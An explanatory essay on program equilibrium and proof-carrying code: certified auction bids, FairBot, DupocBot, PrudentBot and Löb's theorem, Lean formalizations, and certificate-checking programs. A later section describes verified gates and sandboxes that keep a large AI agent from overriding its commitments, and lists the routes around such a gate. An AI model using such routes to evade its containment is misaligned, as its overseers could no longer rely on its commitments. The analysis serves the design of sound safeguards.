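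For the case in the top row, Bai and colleagues print the whole argument, which takes four lemmas. One shows that Other(b, v, m) is 0, because the definition gives 0 when m is greater than b. Another shows that m is not less than or equal to v, which is simple arithmetic that Coq can prove automatically. A third uses that result and the definition of Truthful to show that Truthful(v, m) is 0. The last concludes that the two gains are equal. The other five cases go the same way, and a checker can confirm every step with no built-in knowledge of auctions.

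Bai and colleagues describe m as the second-highest bid in the whole list. Usually this is the same as the highest rival bid, but suppose the agent bids $80 and its only rival bids $130. The second-highest bid is then the agent's own $80, and the formula gives the owner a gain of 100 − 80 = 20 from an auction that the agent lost. A truthful bid of $100 would also have come second, for a gain of 100 − 100 = 0, so bidding too little would look better than bidding truthfully. Defining m as the highest rival bid fixes this. The printed lemmas are valid under either definition because they treat m as an arbitrary number and never connect it to a list of bids, so a checker would accept them even with the definition that misdescribes the auction.

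The certificate for the English auction, in which bidders openly outbid each other, has a different gap. It shows that an agent shouldn't bid more than the item is worth to its owner, which is useful, but it doesn't rule out giving up too early. Bai and colleagues present it as a proof that the agent should keep bidding until the price reaches the owner's value, but their cases only compare bidding above that value with bidding at or below it. If the item is worth $100 to the owner, an agent that gives up at $60 also bids at or below the value.

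The system is better at detecting a proof that belongs to a different auction. Suppose an auction house runs a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, but hands out the second-price proof to encourage visitors to bid their true values. That would be bad advice, because an agent that values the camera at $100 gains nothing by winning with a bid of $100, but gains $20 by winning with a bid of $80 against a rival's $70. According to Bai and colleagues, the checker finds that the proof doesn't match the published rules, so the agent learns that the recommendation is unsupported.

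### What the auction house left unproven

Bai and colleagues name several other properties that a buyer might care about but did not prove them, including resistance to collusion and to bidders who enter under several names. To see how collusion works, suppose the two highest bidders value the camera at $100 and $90, and nobody else would pay more than $20. The winner normally pays $90, but if the second bidder agrees to stay away, the winner pays $20 and the two can share the $70 saved.

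They don't discuss false bids by the seller, which are a more serious worry for the visiting agent because the seller's side supplies the certificate. Suppose the agent bids $100 and the best genuine rival bids $70. A dishonest house that opens the envelopes early can add a fictitious bid of $99, and the agent pays $99 instead of $70. If the agent had bid $80, the house would have added a bid of $79. The theorem is still true, but it compares the agent's possible bids against the same m. It doesn't apply here because m depends on the agent's bid, and bidding the true value is no longer the best policy.

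To rule this out, the agent would need evidence that the house's software follows the published rules and that the house places none of the bids. Bai and colleagues list whether the implementation matches the rules among the further properties of interest. But a proof about the software couldn't show who is behind a bid.

Bai and colleagues also have the agent request coqchk, a standalone checker for Coq proofs, from the auction house. This undermines the scheme, because a dishonest auction house could supply a program that accepts every proof. The agent can easily avoid this by using its own checker or getting one from an independent source.

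Bai and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can only use rules it already recognizes. One that knows only the English auction will ignore a house that runs any other kind. They hoped to overcome this with shared vocabularies for describing auctions, and they also planned to build a working auction house. In 2013 they had only definitions and proofs in Coq, which are enough to show that a visitor could check such a theorem mechanically.

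### Safe guests, sound advice and cooperation

The airline's certificate shows that the shopping agent is limited in what it can do to its host on every run, whatever its owner wants. The auction house's certificate shows which bid serves the buyer best under the published rules. It doesn't restrict anyone, so the buyer's agent can still bid something else.

Neither kind of certificate would help players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with unreadable programs. A program that always defects can satisfy every limit on memory, messages and running time as easily as one that cooperates. A proof like the auction house's would show that defection is the dominant strategy. The rules of a second-price auction are designed so that honesty is in each bidder's interest. Without such rules, a certificate has to be about what a particular program will do.

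### Agents that sell each other skills

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis under Necula, proposes a broader market for certified programs in his essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* (2026). He imagines AI agents that improve themselves by acquiring skills from each other as modules of code, somewhat as bacteria exchange genes. An agent could sell its best modules even to competitors with good reason to distrust it, because the buyer would run a proof checker before installing anything.

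Chlipala argues against relying on signatures by citing an attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript package. A new maintainer took over the package and inserted malicious code that ran only in specific circumstances related to bitcoin. A signature would have correctly confirmed that the malicious code came from the package's maintainer.

Chlipala distinguishes three styles of specification that a seller might prove. *Isolation* means that a module doesn't interfere with the rest of the system. Memory safety is an example, as are most of the airline's demands. Isolation is the easiest to prove, because languages such as Rust automate much of the work. *Functional correctness* specifies exactly what the module computes, and usually takes its author the most effort. For a bidding module, it could mean always submitting the owner's true value. Together with the auction theorem, such a proof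 would give the owner a good reason to use the module in a second-price auction.

The third style, *side-channel security*, concerns information that leaks through a computer's physical behavior, such as the time a calculation takes. If a bidding module took slightly longer when its owner's value was higher, an auction house could estimate that value by timing the module, even if the module never disclosed it. The model behind the 1996 packet filters did not include timing. A sandbox, which confines a program while it runs, typically doesn't stop such leaks, and it can't show that a module computes the right answer.

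Researchers have built substantial prototypes for each style, but the marketplace is only a proposal. Chlipala warns that choosing the right specification is still hard. A proof of the wrong property may leave the buyer worse off than no proof, because it creates false confidence. A claim that a program will cooperate would fall under functional correctness, since it is about what the program outputs. Cooperation is also awkward to specify for a single module, because whether a program should cooperate depends on what the other program will do, which may in turn depend on the first program.

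## Programs that search for proofs of each other's cooperation

One way to handle this circularity is to build it into the program. Barasz and colleagues define FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. The opponent doesn't supply a certificate, so FairBot has to do all the work of finding a proof.

The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode any program or proof as a number, so "B cooperates with A" can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

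FairBot is an idealization, because if no proof exists, a search without a limit never ends. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version that always finishes. In the code that Critch and colleagues give, DupocBot(k) does the following:

1. Search for a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k).
2. If there is one, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

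### Why a defector cannot exploit it

If DupocBot cooperates, it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates. The proof system is sound, so the opponent does cooperate. DupocBot is therefore unexploitable, and so is FairBot. The argument works for every k and every opponent, including a million-line program written to deceive DupocBot. The search doesn't have to be thorough, since missing a proof only makes DupocBot defect more often.

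FairBot's proof system must be sound, though. Suppose FairBot used PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". Adding this axiom doesn't create a contradiction if PA itself is consistent. An opponent could then follow the rule "cooperate if PA proves that 0 = 1, and otherwise defect". The false axiom implies that PA proves 0 = 1, and hence that the opponent cooperates. FairBot would accept this proof and cooperate, and the opponent would defect.

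The length limit, k, determines which cooperative opponents DupocBot can recognize. Ten characters are too few to prove anything even about a one-line program. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, ample for such a program. But if a cooperative opponent's code is tangled, there may be no proof of its cooperation that fits within k characters, and DupocBot then defects.

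### Two FairBots

When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch and colleagues put this case to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had about five minutes to discuss it. Around 95% wrongly predicted that the searches would find no proof and both copies would defect.

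The explanation is a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. Write □P for "there is a proof of P in PA". The theorem is:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

In words, if PA can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then PA can prove P. So PA can prove such a statement only when it can also prove P, which is surprising because the statement seems safe to assert for any P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to "there is no proof that 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

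Barasz and colleagues, who credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, also give a version for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of these lines:

| | Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | □B → A | FairBot₁'s code |
| 2 | □A → B | FairBot₂'s code |
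| 3 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements yields a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 5 |

The argument uses facts about the programs only in lines 1 and 2. Neither line depends on the programming language, variable names or comments, so the small edits that make two CliqueBots defect on each other don't affect the argument. The two FairBots can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems include a common core strong enough for this argument.

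Two DupocBots cooperate because both look for proofs of cooperation, although mutual defection might seem just as self-consistent. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. The same theorem makes two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot.

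### How the proof avoids an endless regress

Most people who predict defection imagine that FairBot₁ must prove that FairBot₂ proves that FairBot₁ proves, and so on forever. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this with a sentence that refers to itself. A standard technique in logic produces a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if there is a proof of Ψ, then P". Here P could be "both programs cooperate". The proof then runs as follows:

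| | Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ψ → (□Ψ → P) | How Ψ is built |
| 2 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P) | Proofs of line 1, Ψ and □Ψ combine into a proof of P |
| 3 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | If a proof exists, checking it step by step proves that it exists |
| 4 | □Ψ → □P | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □P → P | The assumption of the theorem |
| 6 | □Ψ → P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Ψ | Line 6 is equivalent to Ψ |
| 8 | □Ψ | Lines 1 to 7 are a proof of Ψ |
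| 9 | P | Lines 6 and 8 |

The argument takes nine lines. Only line 5 uses a fact about the programs, which is that each one cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

### What changes when proofs have a length limit

Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but DupocBot stops at k characters. If the shortest proof of mutual cooperation were always a little longer than k, two DupocBots would defect. Critch ruled this out for large k with a bounded version of the theorem. Write □ₙP for "there is a proof of P with at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate". The bounded theorem is:

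> If PA proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, and f(k) grows fast enough, then there is a threshold k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

The function f sets the length limit, and for DupocBot it is simply f(k) = k. (The proof system also has to write numbers compactly, in binary for instance, and Critch allows abbreviations.)

How fast is fast enough depends on how the proof of cooperation grows as k increases. The proof's general argument is the same for every k, so its length is fixed. Only the number k has to be filled in, and writing it in binary takes about log₂ k digits, so doubling k adds one digit. If, for illustration, the proof takes 1,000,000 + 100 × log₂ k characters, it is about 2,000 characters too long when k = 1,000,000, but it fits easily when k = 2,000,000 or more.

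The main complication is line 3 of the table above, because a proof that another proof exists may be much longer than the original. E(n) is the length of this second proof when the original has n characters. Critch's condition is that f(k) eventually exceeds E(c × log k) for every constant c. He expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k. Without assuming this, Duclaux and colleagues proved that E(n) in their system is at most a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough for DupocBot, because k eventually exceeds any power of log k.

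However, k may have to be very large. Ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³², and no computer could store a text that long. The degree of 16 is only an upper bound, and the real requirement is probably far smaller. But the theorem only guarantees that a threshold exists and doesn't give its value, and Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths among their open problems.

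Critch also proved that programs with different code and different limits cooperate if both limits are large enough and each program allows extra proof length for a longer opponent. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of slightly more than 6ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent with ℓ characters of code. This is about 6 million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters, and 6 trillion for an opponent of a million. Smaller allowances can also work, but a recipient that must find its own proofs needs a larger budget for a larger program.

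### PrudentBot and the opponents that always cooperate

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They imagine someone with a cold who could stay home or go out and infect friends. The virus could in theory mutate into something worse, but it won't, whatever the patient does. One can describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating, but nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by spreading the infection.

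Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X only if two proofs exist:

- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent". CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and earns 3. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

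To see why it needs the stronger system, consider how one would prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot:

1. DefectBot defects against FairBot, by its code.
2. So if PA also proved "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", PA would be inconsistent.
3. PA is consistent.
4. So PA has no such proof, and FairBot defects.

Step 3 is an axiom of PA+1, but PA cannot prove it. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would find no proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against copies of itself. When PrudentBot uses PA+1 for the DefectBot check, FairBot passes, and the argument with Löb's theorem then proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot.

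PrudentBot could use an even stronger system to check how X treats DefectBot, which would let it cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk. But it needs some test of this kind. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program bases its decision only on what PA proves about the opponent's behavior toward it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then the program also cooperates with CooperateBot. In both cases PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so the program cannot distinguish them.

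### The cost of searching

Searching through all strings soon becomes infeasible. The code that Critch and colleagues print uses a 100-character alphabet, so each additional character in k multiplies the number of strings by 100. Even with k = 10, which is too short for any useful proof, a computer that checked a billion strings per second would need about 3,000 years. By contrast, the time needed to check a single proof is roughly proportional to its length.

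DupocBot can stop searching as soon as it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but it must try every string before it defects. It therefore takes longest against uncooperative opponents.

The bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order in which DupocBot tries the strings. Critch and colleagues point out that if the proof of mutual cooperation came first, both programs would find it in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a more intelligent search could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

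The argument for cooperation assumes that the program cooperates if a short enough proof exists. This is true of an exhaustive search, but an intelligent search may miss a proof. The programmer must then ensure that the search covers the proof needed for cooperation. Alternatively, the other owner could supply that proof, which would make the search unnecessary.

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of searching for a proof. If each program always ran the other, neither would finish, because A would run B, which would run A, and so on. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the code for EpsilonGroundedFairBot, which avoids this problem by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move. When two copies play each other with ε = 0.05, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average,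 and both cooperate.

The program also cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, for an average payoff of −0.05, so it is slightly exploitable. It also needs enough time to run the opponent repeatedly. For a small opponent, this takes much less computation than searching for proofs, but a large AI system may take a lot of computation to run even once.

### Checking the results in Lean

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so two groups have translated them into Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine programs. The researchers wrote a proof by hand of the outcome for each of the 45 possible pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. They then built a system of AI agents that takes a description of a strategy in ordinary language and tries to produce a theorem that Lean accepts. Without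 human help, the system proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again. That is an impressive rate for self-referential arguments, although proving known results is easier than settling open cases.

Duclaux and colleagues went further with a formalization of about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions and main statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. The work took about two months. About 96,000 lines went into proving a single step, that E(n) is at most a polynomial. To rely on the results, a reader has to examine only ten definitions besides Lean itself and an existing library of mathematical logic.

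This work exposed a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked as easy. The program DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate. The "if" statement is automatically true whenever DIMCID defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once k is large.

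Duclaux and colleagues also determined how DupocBot and CupodBot play against each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The proof system Duclaux and colleagues use treats the two words symmetrically, so the same swap turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs therefore always make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome, but they could not use the symmetry because they had not specified a proof system that guarantees it.

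In their main analysis, Duclaux and colleagues use a library of eight programs and the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 from the game at the start. All the proof searches have the same large limit k.

| Program | Rule | DupocBot's move, then the program's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defect | Defect, defect |
| TitForTatBot | Copy the opponent's move against CooperateBot | Cooperate, cooperate |
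| DBot | Do the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot | Open: DBot cooperates, DupocBot may not |
| OBot | Cooperate if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Defect, defect |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or a program that mirrors it | Open: EBot cooperates, DupocBot may not |
| DupocBot | Cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent does | Cooperate, cooperate |
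| CupodBot | Defect if there is a proof that the opponent does | Defect, cooperate |

Each owner may pick one program or choose at random among several. Assuming DupocBot defects in the two open cases, the game has 21 extreme equilibria, and mixing these gives all the others. In 16, both sides always cooperate, and in four they always defect. In the remaining one, they both cooperate with probability 11/18.

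DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player uses it with probability at least 1/9. For example, a player may use CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third. Against this mixture, DefectBot earns 3 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3 = 2, the same as a cooperator. With any less DupocBot in that mixture, DefectBot would earn more than a cooperator.

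Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. When they assumed that DupocBot cooperates in the two open cases, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

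These results depend on the choice of programs. They also ignore the computation that the search requires, which might matter more. Suppose that running DupocBot lowers its owner's payoff even slightly, while running CooperateBot does not. Two DupocBots are then no longer in equilibrium, because either owner could switch to CooperateBot, still receive 2 and avoid the loss. The other owner would then do better with DefectBot, which receives 3. PrudentBot would remove the incentive to switch to CooperateBot, since it defects against CooperateBot, but it has its own problem when proofs have a length limit.

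### Proving that a search has failed

The two open cases in the table have the same cause. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot(k) cooperates with DBot only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that DBot will cooperate. That proof would have to show that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot, which means showing that no proof of at most k characters establishes "DefectBot cooperates".

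As with PrudentBot, the proof must show not only that DefectBot defects, which is obvious, but also that the system doesn't prove anything false within k characters.

Duclaux and colleagues show with a program called AntiBot that short proofs of failure cannot exist in every case. AntiBot(k) searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that AntiBot(k) defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. The argument goes like this:

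1. Suppose the search succeeds. Then AntiBot cooperates, although there is a proof that it defects. That is impossible in a sound system, so the search fails.
2. Since the search fails, AntiBot defects.
3. Now suppose there were a certificate of at most k characters showing that the search fails and that AntiBot therefore defects.
4. That certificate would be exactly the kind of proof that AntiBot was looking for, so the search would have succeeded. This contradicts step 1.

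So any certificate for this failed search must be longer than k characters. One does exist, because there are only finitely many strings to rule out. Even a proof slightly longer than k characters would be far quicker to check than 100ᵏ strings, but DupocBot(k) wouldn't find it, because it only searches proofs of up to k characters.

Whether the certificate DupocBot needs against DBot is too long depends on an open problem in logic, which the artificial case of AntiBot doesn't settle. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". The system can prove Con(n) for each particular n, and logicians have shown that the proof needs at least n^ε characters for some ε greater than 0. If DupocBot(k) could find its proof against DBot, the system could prove Con(n) in only about n characters for n close to k, but nobody knows whether proofs that short exist.

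Duclaux and colleagues studied 12 programs, and in 9 of the 78 pairs the outcome depends on whether a short certificate exists. They proved what happens in each case. For example, if there is no short certificate for DupocBot and DBot, DupocBot defects and earns 3 instead of 2, so its owner benefits from its failure to find a proof.

Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot with a length limit, which answers another question that Critch and colleagues had left open. This version still defects against CooperateBot. But before it can cooperate with DupocBot or a copy of itself, it must prove that the opponent's proof search against DefectBot fails. If no proof of this fits within k characters, it defects against both opponents. The original PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system for this step, one with the added axiom "PA is consistent". Adding the axiom does not raise the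 length limit, so the limited version would need a higher limit.

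## Programs that hand each other proofs of cooperation

Two DupocBots would cooperate, but each would first have to find a proof on its own. In *AI cooperation in practice*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, the user cousin_it described similar programs that try every possible proof up to a huge length, and guessed that the proof they need is about 10,000 bits long. A reader replied that even a computer the size of the universe could search only up to about 500 bits.

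Another reader suggested that the programs give each other their proofs. Each program would receive the opponent's code and a proof, check the proof, and cooperate if it is valid. A proof of 10,000 bits takes up little more than a kilobyte, so checking it should be quick.

The reader proposed that B's proof should show that B cooperates whenever the code and proof it receives pass the same check that B's own proof has to pass. To prove "B cooperates with A" instead, B's owner would need to know A's code in advance. A proof that B always cooperates would avoid this problem, but anyone could then exploit B.

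### A check that refers to itself

The reader called this check ChecksOut. It takes the text of a program, q, and a second text, r. It accepts the pair (q, r) if r is a valid proof of this statement:

> For all texts x and y, if ChecksOut accepts (x, y), then q cooperates when it receives (x, y).

ChecksOut appears in its own definition, which looks like a vicious circle. Economists have had the same problem with contracts. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) gives the example of Pennsylvania, which doesn't tax people who work there but live in another state if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. A reciprocal agreement is one that exempts the residents of any state with a reciprocal agreement. Peters and Szentes gave every contract a code number and constructed a contract that refers to its own number.

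The same method works for ChecksOut. Start with a template, which is the text of a checker with one blank in it. The template's instructions are:

1. Take the text in the blank, and insert a copy of that text into its own blank. Call the resulting program T.
2. Accept (q, r) if r is a valid proof that q cooperates on every pair that T accepts.

Now fill the blank with the text of the template itself. The result is ChecksOut. When it carries out instruction 1, it inserts the template into the template's blank, which produces the text of ChecksOut. So T is ChecksOut, and instruction 2 is the definition above. (The sketch in the discussion leaves out one of the template's inputs, but this is easy to repair.)

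ChecksOut never runs T, so there is no endless loop. It only writes T's text into the statement that the last line of r must match, then checks r line by line.

### Two programs that check

The simplest program that uses this check, which I will call CheckBot here, does the following:

1. Receive the opponent's code and proof.
2. If ChecksOut accepts them, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

CheckBot's own certificate must prove that it cooperates on every pair that ChecksOut accepts. The argument is very short:

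1. Let x and y be any texts, and suppose that ChecksOut accepts (x, y).
2. When CheckBot receives (x, y), it runs ChecksOut on them, by its code.
3. ChecksOut accepts, so CheckBot cooperates, by its code.

A participant in the discussion asked how a program could quickly get such a proof without knowing the opponent's code. The program doesn't need that code, because the proof covers all texts x and y at once. The proof also doesn't depend on how ChecksOut works inside. CheckBot's owner can therefore write the certificate once and send it to every opponent.

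When two CheckBots meet, each receives a valid certificate, so each cooperates. This result doesn't require Löb's theorem. CheckBot's move, unlike DupocBot's, depends only on the proof it receives, so anyone can find the outcome by running two checks.

Soundness is what protects CheckBot from exploitation. Suppose A is a CheckBot and cooperates with some program B:

1. ChecksOut accepted B's certificate, since A cooperates in no other case.
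2. The proof system is sound, so B really does cooperate on every pair that ChecksOut accepts.
3. B receives A's code and A's certificate, and ChecksOut accepts this pair.
4. So B cooperates.

As with DupocBot, the argument holds for an opponent of any size. But unlike DupocBot, step 3 requires A's certificate to reach B intact. If a transmission error damages it, B can reject it and defect without breaking its promise. A has accepted B's certificate and cooperates, so A's owner gets −1. B's owner gets 3 and has no reason to report the error. A's owner should therefore make sure, before the game starts, that B will run on the right file.

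### A short gate in front of a large agent

CheckBot can only play this game, but the owner of a large agent can put the same few instructions in front of the agent's other code. This gate runs ChecksOut on whatever the opponent has sent. If ChecksOut accepts, the agent cooperates and stops. Otherwise, the agent runs its million lines of code or its neural network to choose a move.

The certificate is nearly the same as CheckBot's. It doesn't have to describe the neural network, because the agent doesn't run the network when the check succeeds. Anyone can therefore verify the agent's commitment, even if the program is far too complicated to analyze.

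The gate protects the opponent more than it protects the agent's owner. Suppose an uncertified program gets the neural network to cooperate and then defects. The certificate is still true, because it only covers pairs that pass the check, but the agent's owner gets −1. To be unexploitable, the agent must defect whenever the check fails, so the network has no influence on this move.

Most real agreements are also harder than a game with a single move. Cooperating might mean making deliveries for a year, and the agent has to keep running during that time. The proof must then show that the rest of the agent cannot interfere with the gate. Suppose the gate stores the word "cooperate" in memory, and another part of the agent changes it to "defect" before the move goes out. To rule this out and close the other ways around the gate, the owner has to prove that the rest of the agent cannot:

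- change the gate's code, its stored decision, or the files it is checking;
- send a move to the opponent without going through the gate;
- use up the time or memory that the gate needs to finish.

The ban on changing the gate's memory is the kind of property that Necula and Lee certified for packet filters. None of these proofs requires understanding how the neural network makes its decisions. If the agent's code and the gate share one memory, though, the owner has to show that no instruction in a million lines writes to the gate's part of it. It is much easier to run the agent's code in a sandbox that cannot access the gate's memory.

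Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*, built a web browser, Quark, on this plan. They verified its kernel, a few hundred lines of code, in Coq. About a million lines of ordinary browser code run in sandboxes and can reach the network, disk and keyboard only by sending requests to the kernel. Even if an attacker takes over any component that handles content from the internet, apart from the kernel, a tab cannot read another site's cookies or affect how the kernel deals with another tab.

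They also had to close some indirect routes of attack. The component that draws web pages could have displayed a false address, so the kernel writes the address bar itself. The kernel also never reads anything from that component, so an attacker who controls it cannot use it to influence the kernel. With some optimization, Quark was about as fast on average as WebKit, the standard browser engine it contains.

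Quark suggests that it is practical to control a very large program with a small verified gate. But the Coq proof covers the kernel and not the sandboxes, so the sandboxes are part of the trusted base. The guarantees also apply only to what passes through the kernel. Similarly, a gate could guarantee that an agent sends a $500 payment, but not that a report it delivers is worth reading.

### What to do about CooperateBot

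CooperateBot cooperates on every pair of texts, including every pair that ChecksOut accepts, and its owner can easily prove this. CheckBot then cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2, instead of the 3 it would earn by defecting. Barasz and colleagues saw the same flaw in FairBot.

The remedy is to require more of the certificate. Let StrictCheck be a check built from the same kind of template, except that r must prove a stronger statement:

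> For all texts x and y, q cooperates when it receives (x, y) **if and only if** StrictCheck accepts (x, y).

StrictBot is CheckBot with StrictCheck in place of ChecksOut. Its certificate is only slightly longer, because it has to show both that StrictBot cooperates when StrictCheck accepts and that it defects when StrictCheck rejects. CooperateBot cannot have a certificate of this kind, because it cooperates even with an opponent that sends an empty file as its proof, which StrictCheck rejects.

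| Opponent, with the best certificate it can have | CheckBot's move, then the opponent's | StrictBot's move, then the opponent's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| DefectBot | Defect, defect | Defect, defect |
| CheckBot | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect |
| StrictBot | Defect, defect | Cooperate, cooperate |

PrudentBot also defects against CooperateBot, but it has to prove that another program's search fails. StrictBot avoids this difficulty because it doesn't search; it defects when one particular proof is invalid. Its owner can prove the "only if" part by pointing to the "otherwise" clause in its code.

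The stricter promise also makes cooperation more stable. If running the check slightly lowers an owner's payoff, CheckBot's owner, like DupocBot's, can avoid that loss by switching to a certified CooperateBot. Against StrictBot, an owner who switches gets −1, so switching isn't worthwhile. Critch and colleagues expected something similar of PrudentBot, which could drive CooperateBots out of a population and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

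However, the "if and only if" condition excludes more than CooperateBot. A large agent with a strict gate cannot use its judgment to cooperate with an old partner that has no certificate. CheckBot and StrictBot also defect against each other, as the table shows. CheckBot requires proof that StrictBot cooperates with every program that passes ChecksOut, but StrictBot defects against a certified CooperateBot, which passes. StrictBot rejects CheckBot because CheckBot cooperates with that CooperateBot. Both programs are unexploitable and can cooperate, but their owners get nothing because they chose different specifications.

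### When two checks differ

A participant in the 2010 discussion soon raised a more general form of this problem. There are many ways to write ChecksOut that differ only in their text, and the participant saw no reason why programs with different versions would cooperate. The reader who had made the proposal agreed that such programs would cooperate only with opponents whose text was similar enough, and added that they would need compatible proof systems anyway. The reader concluded that the idea was a possible optimization, not a solution to the problem in the original post.

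The objection is right, and searching harder for a proof would not answer it. Suppose B's owner makes a copy of ChecksOut, called Check₂, with one variable renamed. Each check refers to its own text, so ChecksOut looks for a last line about ChecksOut, and Check₂ looks for a last line about Check₂. No pair passes both checks, since a proof has only one last line. A's certificate ends in a statement about ChecksOut, so Check₂ rejects it and B defects. But A requires a proof that B cooperates on every pair that ChecksOut accepts. A's own code and certificate are such a pair, so the statement B would have to prove is false.

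Programs that search for proofs don't have this trouble. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, considered four quite different designs:

- DupocBot;
- PrudentBot;
- EpsilonGroundedFairBot, which simulates its opponent;
- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

Any two of the four programs cooperate, as long as PrudentBot accepts opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability. If PrudentBot required certainty, EpsilonGroundedFairBot would fail the test because it occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot defects against all four, and they defect against it.

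These four designs are compatible because each examines what the opponent will do in this particular game, regardless of how the opponent decides. But a proof about one opponent is useless against the next. CheckBot's certificate works for every opponent because it refers to a check instead of an opponent, but both sides must use the same check.

The proposer may have conceded too much, though, because two agents with gates have to agree only on the check that their certificates refer to, whereas two CliqueBots must match in every character. Everything else about the agents can differ, including their language, neural network and purpose. The check is much smaller than a whole agent, and it doesn't change each time somebody updates an agent.

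### Making the checks compatible

The natural remedy is to publish one check as a standard. Every certificate would then refer to the published text, but the agents would not have to run it. An owner who prefers a faster checker in another programming language could add a proof that it accepts every pair the published check accepts. The certificate would then show that if the published check accepts a pair, so does this agent's checker, and that if this agent's checker accepts, the agent cooperates. For their own protection, owners would also want to prove that their checker accepts nothing the published one rejects.

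So proofs of equivalence are useful only once there is a common text. They cannot reconcile ChecksOut with Check₂, because the two are not equivalent.

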